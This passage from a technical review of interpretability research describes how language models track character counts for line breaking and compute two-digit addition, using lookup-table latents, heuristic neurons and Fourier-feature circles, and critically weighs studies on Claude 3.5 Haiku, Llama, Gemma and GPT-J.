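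### Causal tests

Probes and PCA can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, the researchers set the character-count subspace to zero in one early layer and, as a comparison, removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the character-count subspace had a large effect on the model's prediction loss only where the next token was a newline. This kind of test can mislead if other concepts share the subspace, but that is less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

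Their second test changed the count and left the text alone. In the aluminum prompt, they replaced the activation a on the last word with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average activation for the true count of 42 and μ_c is the average for some other count c. They did this in three adjacent early layers. They also adjusted the count on the word before, so that the two positions stayed consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They repeated both experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for the characters remaining, with similar results.

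These tests are good evidence that the model uses the count and that the subspace contains what it uses. They can't show whether latents or curves describe the model better, because both descriptions predict the same outcome. Changing μ₄₂ to μ_c moves a point along the curve and also turns some latents down and others up. The tests also don't isolate the boundary heads' offsets. The evidence for those offsets is the analysis of the weights and the heads' attention on real text, which peaks at different distances from the end of the line, as the weights predict.

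Some attention heads that attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which in code diffs marks a place where a line count might restart. To test these heads more directly, the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline properly.

They then tried 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability somewhat from its original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply came mostly from code, such as ">>" and "}}". The more a string distracted the heads, the more the newline's probability tended to fall. The researchers had inferred this failure from what the heads do elsewhere, so it supports the mechanism better than another successful prediction on ordinary text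 would.

### Dual descriptions with different costs

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the descriptions in terms of latents and geometry are dual. The activations of the ten latents contain the same information as a position on the curve, apart from what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A boundary head can be described by the weights it gives to pairs of latents or by how far it slides the curve, and neither description is false.

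The paper's second conclusion is that the latents are harder to understand (the "complexity tax"). It doesn't quantify this, but we can make a rough count. If line width had ten latents, as the character count does, one boundary head would need a table of 100 pair weights, and three heads would need 300. A general linear map between two six-dimensional spaces has 36 entries, so the geometry alone simplifies the description less than one might expect. The regularity of the curve simplifies it more, because a single offset can then summarise most of what a head does.

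Gurnee and colleagues say that the geometric analysis took a lot of researchers' time and is straightforward only when the variable is already known. They first tried working without latents but made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't cleanly represent. They then used latents to find out which quantities to look for and where. They relied on latents throughout for the semantic steps, such as working out that element 13 is aluminum. They call their result an existence proof more than a general recipe.

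### Line breaking in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where one belonged.

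Gemma-2 models managed 71% to 78%, and Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters 61% to 68%. GPT-2 never got above 20%, even in its largest version. The much smaller Pythia-410m reached 64%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data. They then trained linear probes for the character count at every layer and ran PCA at the best one:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer | Variance in the first three directions |
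|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

In the models with good probes, the averages form smooth, ordered curves, and individual latents tile the line. In Llama-3.1-8B, one latent's tuning curve peaks near character 62, and in Gemma-2-9B another peaks near 69. The peaks of the 20 latents that vary most with position cover almost the whole line. Automatic labels often missed the latents' role as tiles. In circuit analysis, an analyst usually identifies a latent by its label, so tiles with unrelated labels don't look like parts of one set.

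Sinii and Balagansky's results differ from the Haiku study's in two ways. They found the strongest signal later in the network, never in the first two layers, and three dimensions captured most of the variance, whereas capturing 95% in Haiku took six. The first difference is hard to interpret because they chose layers using a linear probe, and the layer where one straight direction works best may not be the layer where the curve is clearest. The data may partly explain the second difference.

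Using one line width is a more serious limitation. With every line limited to 150 characters, the count and the characters remaining always add up to 150, so a latent that peaks at character 62 could equally be tracking 88 characters remaining. In Haiku these are two separate curves, and the boundary heads compute the difference between them. The reproduction supports the existence of ordered, tiled curves for position in a line, but it provides no evidence about the comparison because it includes no interventions or analysis of boundary heads.

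An earlier page, Sinii (2026), *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, is an unfinished draft. It promises results contrary to Anthropic's but has placeholder text where the findings should be, so it is neither a second reproduction nor evidence against Anthropic's results.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also finds a helix-like curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's top three directions at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors at every width tested. Sinii and Balagansky's probe picked out the same layer, so in Llama the shape and its causal role seem to occur at the same layer. Even the unmodified model was not very precise. On widths up to 300 characters, its first newline missed the target by 13.5 characters on average.

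In Gemma 3 4B, the clearest geometry and the strongest causal effect appear in different layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22, which fits Sinii and Balagansky's best layer for that model. In the early layers, the averages look more like a compressed line. Yet the subspace has a stronger causal effect on newline prediction in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral appears. The later layers also contain neurons with peaked tuning curves, but removing them reduces newline accuracy only slightly. An analyst who chose the layer with the clearest curve would be studying a layer where the count affects the model's output less.

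### Other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether the pattern extends beyond line breaking. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, they studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number.

For each attention head, they computed the distances between the average vectors for all pairs of values, before and after the head's query matrix acts on them. The head's "twist score" is one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. They also counted "selective" latents, whose peak activation is more than three times their mean. Dictionaries were available only for the Gemma models.

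| Quantity | Directions for 90% of variance | Selective latents in the top 20, Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Highest twist score, Gemma models | Highest twist score, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15 and 9 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 7 and 8 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 8 and 10 | 0.14–0.22 | 0.24 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | 12 and 10 | 0.21–0.29 | 0.72 |

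Table columns, like bracket depth, needed only one direction. Bassi and Tomar propose that a quantity forms a clean, tiled, one-dimensional curve when the model can read it off the current token, and a messier shape when it depends on earlier tokens or on meaning. Haiku's character count fits this rule poorly, since it depends on every token in the line and still forms a clean tiled curve. Gurnee and colleagues also found curves with ringing for table rows and columns in Haiku.

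The bracket result, the study's best example of tiling, is weaker than it looks. Depth 0 has its own direction, while the vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so one direction can explain most of the variance by separating depth 0 from all other depths. A latent that fires only at depth 0 also counts as selective, so a high number of selective latents doesn't show that they cover the range of depths. The probe for bracket depth was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data.

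The twist scores need similar care. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that did exactly what the toy clock does would score zero. A high score means the head distorts the arrangement. Bassi and Tomar partly address this by checking whether the values stay in order along the main direction after the query matrix has acted. The values largely stay in order for indentation in Qwen3-4B, with rank correlations of at least 0.77, though this is not a demanding standard with only six levels. The correlations for orders of magnitude are 0.23 or less. Neither measure tests whether a head compares two quantities, which would require looking at the query and key sides together.

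Bassi and Tomar also replaced a token's components along the three directions that best separate the values with those from a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, this cut the probe's accuracy from 95% to 28%, while swapping components along random directions made almost no difference. But replacing the components that distinguish the values should lower a probe's accuracy, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the model's own output depends on those directions.

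Their clearest negative result was for numbers. Half or more of the top latents were selective in some layers, but the tuning curves were erratic, and none rose or fell steadily with magnitude. This may be due as much to the labels as to the models, because Bassi and Tomar sorted numbers only by order of magnitude, so 12 and 97 counted as the same value. A latent that fires for numbers ending in 7 would look erratic on that scale even if it were regular on another.

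## Addition as a circuit of lookup tables and heuristics

Number latents are easier to label in two-digit addition because there are only 10,000 sums with both operands between 0 and 99, so researchers can run them all and see exactly when each latent fires. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers all 10,000 sums correctly, and found a circuit that looks like a memorised table combined with rules of thumb. Their 18-layer research model has less precise versions of the same families of latents and gets 98.6% of the sums right.

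### Operand plots

An operand plot is a 100-by-100 grid with the first operand, a, along one axis and the second, b, along the other. Each cell shows how strongly a latent fires on the "=" token of the prompt "calc: a+b=". The plot covers every problem, so it fully describes the latent's behaviour on this task.

A latent that depends on only one operand produces stripes parallel to an axis. One that fires whenever b ends in 9 produces ten thin lines, and one that fires when b is near 57 produces a single wide band. Diagonal stripes mean that the latent depends on the sum, because a + b is constant along a diagonal. A latent for "the sum ends in 5" produces twenty diagonal stripes, for the sums 5, 15 and so on up to 195.

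A regular grid of points means that the latent fires only when both operands meet a condition on their last digits. For example, "a ends in 6 and b ends in 9" gives 100 points, spaced ten apart in each direction. A single blob means that both operands have to be near particular values, and a single point would mean that the latent fires for just one problem.

Without these plots, the researchers made mistakes in interpreting latents. For example, one latent fires when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, but they thought it represented "the sum ends in 5" because numbers ending in 5 followed it in ordinary text. Both descriptions fit the same text samples, but an operand plot would show diagonals for a latent that fires on every sum ending in 5, and it shows a grid of points for this one.

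### The graph for 36+59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", latents on the operands represent each number's last digit, exact value and rough size. From these latents, the graph has three main paths, one for the last digit of the answer and two for its size, at low and moderate precision. In the latent labels, "_" stands for any digit and "~" for "approximately".

On the last-digit path, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate "_6 + _9" on the "=" token, a lookup-table latent that fires for a particular combination of inputs. This latent activates "sum = _5", which represents sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this step to the table of one-digit sums that people memorise.

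The low-precision path has the same structure. A latent for adding something near 57 feeds one for "~36 + ~60", which feeds one for "sum ~92". These latents are tiles, like the character-count latents.

The paths then meet at "sum = _95", a latent for sums whose last two digits are 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The size estimate can be off by nearly five in either direction without changing the answer. Carrying is unnecessary because the estimate of 92 comes from the whole numbers, not just their tens digits, so it already includes most of the 15 that 6 and 9 contribute.

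When asked how it got 95, Haiku instead says that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph for the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same latents as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

### What happens when latents are suppressed

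To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set each group of latents to the negative of its original activation while holding the attention patterns fixed.

| Suppressed latents | Result |
|---|---|
| "_6" on the first operand | The last-digit path weakens, "sum ~92" stays mostly intact, and the model answers 98 |
| "_9" on the second operand | The last-digit path weakens, and the model answers 91 |
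| Rough size of either operand | The low-precision path weakens, and the last-digit path stays intact |
| "_6 + _9" | The model's predictions spread over a range of about 5 |
| "sum = _95" | The predictions spread over a wider band |

Doubling the remaining digit would explain only one of the two answers. With the 6 suppressed, the model answers 98, and it could have got the final 8 from 9 + 9 = 18. With the 9 suppressed, 6 + 6 = 12 should give 92, but the model answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn readers to take "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

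Even the answer 98 doesn't quite fit the simple explanation, since 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. Some other signal must keep the answer in the nineties. The researchers attribute this to the remaining magnitude latents, and they did find latents for numbers that start with 9. A negative activation also does more than delete the 6, because a latent never goes negative in normal use.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests comes from the method. With attention fixed, suppressing a latent lowers its direct targets almost automatically, because the same linear weights determine both the edge and the effect. The effects further downstream, especially the changed answers, are more informative. They support the claim that the model carries the last digit and the approximate size on separate paths, but they are weaker evidence about the exact arithmetic on each path.

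### The parallelogram constraint

The lookup-table latents may seem like a detour, since a latent could in principle read the two last digits and detect their sum directly. Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof that no single latent can do this. Consider a latent that should fire whenever two numbers add up to 5. Attention heads bring information about both operands to the "=" token, where the residual stream adds it together. The latent's input before its threshold is then

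h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

where p(a) is the contribution of the first operand, q(b) that of the second, and c everything else. The functions p and q can have any shape, so the argument doesn't depend on how the model represents numbers. For the problems 1+4 and 2+3,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) + 2c = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the latent fires for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. The two terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must be above the threshold. The latent therefore also fires for 1+3=4 or 2+4=6.

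A higher threshold doesn't help. If the input is 10 for both correct problems, the inputs for the two wrong ones add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. On an operand plot, the four problems are the corners of a square, and a latent that fires at two opposite corners must also fire at at least one of the other two.

A latent can, however, detect one particular pair of addends. Let p(1) = 1 and q(4) = 1, let every other contribution be zero, and set the threshold at 1.5. The latent then fires only for 1+4. Another latent can do the same for 2+3, and a latent in a later layer can detect "sum = 5" by adding the outputs of the latents for all pairs that sum to 5. The lookup-table latents in Haiku provide this intermediate step.

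The constraint also determines the size of a complete table. Ten ordered pairs of last digits produce a sum ending in 5, from 0+5 to 9+6. Any two of these pairs differ in both digits, and swapping one digit between them changes the sum's ending. A latent that never fires wrongly can therefore cover only one pair, so a table for all ten endings needs 100 latents.

Lindsey and colleagues describe "_6 + _9" as firing for the two digits in either order. Under the constraint, a latent that fires for both 6+9 and 9+6 must also fire for 6+6 or 9+9. If this one fires for neither, an earlier computation must already have combined the operands, because the proof assumes that each operand's contribution is independent of the other. Earlier MLP layers can break that assumption, as can attention patterns or normalisation factors that change with the operands.

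The proof shows that an intermediate step is necessary, but not that the step must be a lookup table. Suppose three latents measure how far the sum exceeds 4, 5 and 6 respectively, and output zero otherwise. Each of them obeys the constraint. A later latent can take the first output, subtract twice the second and add the third. For a sum of 5 this gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for a sum of 7 it gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. The result is zero for every whole-number sum except 5.

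Eighteen such latents and a constant could identify every sum of two single digits, while using one latent per digit pair would take 100. But most of the eighteen would fire on a large share of problems, which a sparsity penalty discourages. A transcoder might therefore learn a lookup table even where a smaller set of broad latents would be enough.

### Connections across all two-digit sums

The graph for 36+59 includes only a few entries of the table. To see the others, Ameisen and colleagues took every Haiku latent that fires on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems and computed the virtual weights between them. Limiting the latents to one task is another way to avoid interference weights. Most of the remaining edges made sense given the operand plots of the latents at each end.

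The weights show a more general version of the circuit in the single graph. Latents for one operand, such as "add something ending in 9", feed lookup-table latents, which feed latents for the sum. For example, the lookup-table latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed the latents that promote numbers ending in 5. Sum latents of different scales then combine into more precise ones.

The circuit also has shortcuts. The "_6 + _9" latent directly promotes every output that ends in 5, and the low-precision latents promote every output in their range. Almost no latent represents the complete answer until the last layers. Before then, the model has many partial clues, each of which rules out some possible answers.

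These weights cover only direct paths along the residual stream, so they omit the attention heads that bring the operands to the "=" token. Some latents also don't fit the scheme. One promotes "simple" numbers (small ones and multiples of 100). Others are weak and roughly periodic, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that these are artefacts of a periodic representation of numbers. A rival, geometric account of addition relies on such a representation.

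The circuit's edges are readable, but there are many of them even for this narrow task. For the 18-layer model, the researchers published the weights among 2,931 latents prominent in two-digit addition, which allows for about 4.3 million pairs.

### The same latents outside arithmetic

The "_6 + _9" latent also fires in text without explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One observation began at minute 6, and the latent fired where the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45. It also fired in a business table in which costs rose by about $9,000 a month, where $35,820 followed $26,880.

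The best example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, which involves the same addition as the original problem, 36+59. The graph for the citation contains five latents recognisable from the arithmetic graphs, along with latents for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

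Replacing "_6 + _9" with the latent for "_9 + _9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which matches the lookup table, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is better evidence for the latent's role than the answer of 98 in the earlier test, because inserting a specific table entry produced the corresponding digit. Suppressing "_6 + _9" affected the answer mostly through the sum latents and only weakly through the shortcut.

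A sum can also serve as an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. Its "4 + 5" latents promote 9, which would be wrong as the final answer, but they also activate later latents that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other latents respond to the type of expression and steer the model towards the multiplication.

Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model determines that a citation or a table calls for addition. Reuse of the same latents across these contexts shows that they belong to a general mechanism and not to memorised strings such as "36+59=95". The mechanism need not be a lookup table, because a model that added numbers by rotating a point on a circle could also use the rotation in all of these contexts.

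### Heuristics in individual neurons

The idea that language models add with many partial rules came from work on neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". On this account, a small share of the MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the operands or the result, such as a range of values, a remainder, certain digits or two identical operands. Each of these neurons makes some answers more likely without adding the numbers itself, and the correct answer gets the most support overall.

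Ameisen and colleagues borrowed their plots from this study and found similar units in Haiku's dictionary. Their main new findings were the lookup-table latents and the connections between units, so they call the circuit a "Graph of Heuristics".

Neurons are useful evidence because they are part of the model itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the same 10,000 sums, they measured how much each neuron contributed to the output and looked for neurons whose contributions depended on some property of the answer.

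For each of the ten possible last digits, they found a neuron that distinguished sums ending in that digit from all others, with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. (A value near 0 is as informative as one near 1 because the neuron still separates the two groups, but in the opposite direction.) They also found neurons for the tens digit and for whether the sum is even or odd. So sum units like those in Haiku can appear without a dictionary. But they searched only for properties of the sum, so the search would not have identified a "_6 + _9" neuron as such.

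In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer and selected those that ranked highly in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's ability to add when they fixed the other late-layer neurons at their average activations. Fixing only the shared neurons quickly damaged this ability, while fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

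This test left the attention heads and the first 16 layers alone, so it shows which neurons matter late in the computation, when the answer is already taking shape. Naganna and colleagues then sorted the shared neurons by the patterns they respond to. For addition in symbols, with several labels allowed per neuron, the counts were:

| What the neuron responds to | Labels |
|---|---|
| Digit pattern of the result | 808 |
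| Remainder of the result | 596 |
| Range of the result | 387 |
| Exact value of the result | 22 |
| Digits, range or remainder of one operand | 406 |
| Range or remainder of both operands | 85 |

Nearly four fifths of the labels concern the result. The neurons most similar to lookup-table latents, those that respond to both operands, account for less than 4%. The choice of late layers may partly explain this, since a model would look up pairs of digits before representing their sum.

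Llama's neurons may also have less need for a lookup table. The parallelogram constraint applies to units that threshold a single sum of their inputs. Ameisen and colleagues say these units include both Haiku's neurons and its transcoder's latents. A Llama neuron instead computes two sums, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity that keeps its sign, and multiplies the result by the other sum.

For whole numbers a and b, a neuron that multiplies the sums a + b − 4 and 6 − a − b has a positive activation only when a + b = 5. Both sums are then positive, whereas for any other total one is positive and the other is zero or negative. The neuron therefore fires positively for 1+4 and 2+3 but not for 1+3 or 2+4, although it has large negative activations for larger totals. A transcoder trained on that layer could not copy this neuron with a single latent. It would have to approximate the neuron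 with several latents, and if each covered one pair of operands, the attribution graph would show a lookup table where the model has one neuron.

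## Addition as movement on circles

On the main rival to the lookup-table account, models add by turning points round circles. A model can represent a number n by the two coordinates

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

A pair of directions that holds these coordinates is called a Fourier feature. Its period, T, is the number of steps in a full turn. With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 then share a point, so the position gives the last digit. With a period of 2, the even numbers sit opposite the odd ones. With a period of 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the position gives the rough size of any number below 100.

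### The Clock algorithm

To add two numbers on a circle, add their angles and drop any full turns. For 18+4:

| Period | Step | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Total, less full turns | Number at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 36° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 22 |

The answer, 22, ends in 2 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so all three circles agree.

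The largest circle alone would be enough if the model could read angles perfectly, but the smaller ones make the answer much easier to pick out. Suppose the correct answer is 22 and the model scores each candidate m by adding up cos 2π(m − 22)/T over circles of period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the period-100 circle alone, 22 scores 1, while 21 and 23 score 0.998. With all four circles, 22 scores 4, while 21 and 23 score only 1.12. The next-highest score is 3.81, for 12 and 32, because they match 22 on the three smaller circles.

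This is harder than adding three hours on the toy clock, which took one fixed rotation. Here the size of the rotation depends on the second number, so no single linear map will do. Adding the two points together as arrows doesn't work either, since the result points halfway between them. The model has to multiply. If x and y are the two angles, then

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

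Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 to explain a one-layer transformer trained only on modular addition, where totals wrap round as they do on a clock. The method later became known as the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that language models trained on ordinary text use it too.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which get 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of two-digit sums right. They first ran GPT-J on the numbers up to 360 and looked for periodic patterns in the residual stream after the first layer. The patterns had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the direction of greatest variation was also close to a straight line. They combined the two findings in one formula:

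h(a) = C × [a, cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T, … ]

The list has nine entries: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a fitted matrix. With only one period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with several periods a generalized helix.

The choice of periods involved some judgement. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, and the period-2 pattern disappeared when they added one more number to the 360 they had analysed. The causal tests are better evidence. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first operand, replaced the activation on that operand with the helix's point for the original number, and measured how far the score (logit) of the original answer rose. The best layer gave these results:

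| What replaced the activation | Rise in the answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real activation for the original number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The same number of principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to four fifths of the numbers also worked on the remaining fifth. One fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But the helix did worse than the principal components when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, so the model's representation of numbers probably contains more than a helix.

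On the "=" token, the researchers found a helix for the answer. At some layers, its nine terms matched the activation better than 27 principal components did. They found that GPT-J computes the sum in three steps. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

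Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the middle step, the addition itself. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities above, but say they don't know the exact mechanism. The title's claim is therefore only partly supported. A lookup table whose entries wrote their answers as points on a circle would also take in two helices and produce a third. The models could also use a different geometric method, such as the "Pizza" algorithm, which some one-layer transformers trained on modular addition use on the same circles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer helix had a weaker effect on the output than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm.

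GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with addition on circles but don't prove it. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 27.9%. The scoring rule above predicts these errors, since 12 and 32 score highest after 22. But a model with one path for the last digit and another for the rough size, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, would make the same mistakes whenever the size estimate was wrong.

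A model could add along the straight part of the helix and ignore the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with a line that fitted GPT-J's numbers with R² = 0.997. For answers up to 100, the line got less than 20% of sums right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. Small errors in position are enough to confuse neighbouring numbers on a line, so a model has some reason to use small circles.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

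*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides the clearest evidence about the middle step. In it, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

The researchers located the computation with distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions so that copying the activation along them from one prompt to another changes a single variable. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". On the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input of the month, weekday and hour questions with at least 93% accuracy. Just after the MLP, they could swap the result but could no longer swap the inputs cleanly. For plain sums, swapping an input worked only 62% to 64% of the time, perhaps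 because the model had already begun to combine the two numbers.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in that MLP whose output directions lay largely within the subspace for the result. With a cut-off they chose by eye, 28 neurons qualified, about 0.2% of the layer. They tested these neurons by setting activations to zero or reversing their signs:

| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
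|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays, 1–7 days later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Months, 1–12 months later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours, 1–24 hours later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |

These effects are large for so few neurons, but they don't show that the 28 can add by themselves, because every other layer was still working in all of these tests. Without the 28, the model still got 24% of plain sums right, far above chance, so other parts must contribute. When the researchers kept only the 28, most of the new errors came from sums with two large operands. The researchers suspect their cut-off missed some neurons with long periods.

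The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 cluster repeats its activation pattern every time the sum rises by 5, and its output direction lies mainly in the plane of the period-5 Fourier feature. The output directions of different clusters are perpendicular, so each cluster can set the angle on its own circle without changing the angles on the others.

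### Heuristics that add up to an angle

Such neurons look like the units in a "bag of heuristics" when examined one at a time. For example, one might respond most when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, which would appear as evenly spaced diagonal stripes on an operand plot. That description is correct but omits the direction in which the neuron writes.

Take an idealised cluster of five neurons with period 5, one for each remainder. The neuron for remainder k writes an arrow at 72k degrees, and its activation is cos(θ − 72k°), where θ is the angle of the sum. For 18+4, θ is 144 degrees. The last column shows how much each neuron adds to the total in that direction:

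| Label from the operand plot | Activation for 18+4 | Contribution towards 144° |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder 0 | −0.81 | 0.65 |
| Remainder 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Remainder 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Remainder 4 | −0.81 | 0.65 |

The sideways parts cancel, so the five arrows add up to one arrow of length 2.5 that points at 144 degrees. The "remainder 2" neuron, which has the correct label, supplies only 40% of that length. The neurons for remainders 0 and 4 together supply 52%, because their negative activations reverse their arrows. A reader who treated each neuron as a vote for its own remainder would count these two as irrelevant or as votes against wrong answers. Removing the "remainder 2" neuron would shorten the total to 1.5 without changing its direction.

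Reversing all five activations would turn the total to the opposite side of the circle. This may be why reversing the 28 real neurons did more damage than removing them, since a reversed arrow points to the wrong answer instead of just adding no information.

Small networks trained only on modular addition come close to this ideal. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each of a network's 512 neurons has a single frequency. Neurons that share a frequency have similar strengths, and their angles are spread roughly evenly round the circle. Llama has only six period-5 neurons, and their arrows are less regular. Feucht and colleagues plotted these arrows for the prompt "four hours after 18:00", scaled each by its neuron's activation, and found that the sum of the arrows pointed roughly at the right angle. The same was true for periods 2, 10 and 20.

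The neurons with periods 50 and 100 barely activated on that prompt. The numbers 2, 22 and 42 have the same position on all four remaining circles, so the model must use something outside these clusters to arrive at 22. This is another sign that the 28 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

The period-2 cluster contains two neurons, one that fires for odd totals and one for even totals. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it. The other circles still indicated roughly the right answer, but the model had lost a signal that distinguishes neighbouring months.

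Some of the neurons also resemble entries in a lookup table. Neurons in Llama's gated MLPs multiply two readings of their input. In one period-5 neuron, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product forms a grid on an operand plot, similar to that of a lookup-table latent. For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between their readings this way. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that this split helps the model combine the inputs, but on plain sums every neuron's readings respond to both numbers. Their evidence is therefore stronger for how the neurons' outputs combine than for how each neuron computes its activation.

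### Six months after August

Llama also represents months and weekdays on circles, which suggests an obvious way to answer the month question. On a circle of twelve months, August is at 240 degrees and six months is half a turn. Adding 180 degrees gives 420, which is 60 after subtracting a full turn, and 60 degrees is February. The other method, mentioned at the start, is to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and convert the total to a month. Both methods give the right answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one Llama uses.

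The model's errors support the second method, because a rotation would treat the step from December to January like any other. Llama correctly answered every month question whose total was 12 or less, but only 55% of those that passed the end of the year. Larger offsets are harder in general, which might explain part of this difference. But a difference remains when the offset is at most 12 months. Based on the published accuracies, Llama correctly answered all 66 of these questions that stay within the year and about 52 of the 78 that don't.

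Patching gives more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the activation from "six months after August" into a plain sum, using only the subspaces they had found for the results of the two tasks. The patched model tended to answer 14, a total that would not exist anywhere if the model had already computed "February" by rotation. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted total more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is "March".

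The 60% includes answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model does not need to represent the hundreds digit in questions about months. A simple explanation for confusing 14 with 114 is that both numbers have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

The same intervention showed that Llama can often add correctly and then fail to convert the total to a month. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, but patching activations from such failed questions into a plain sum still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

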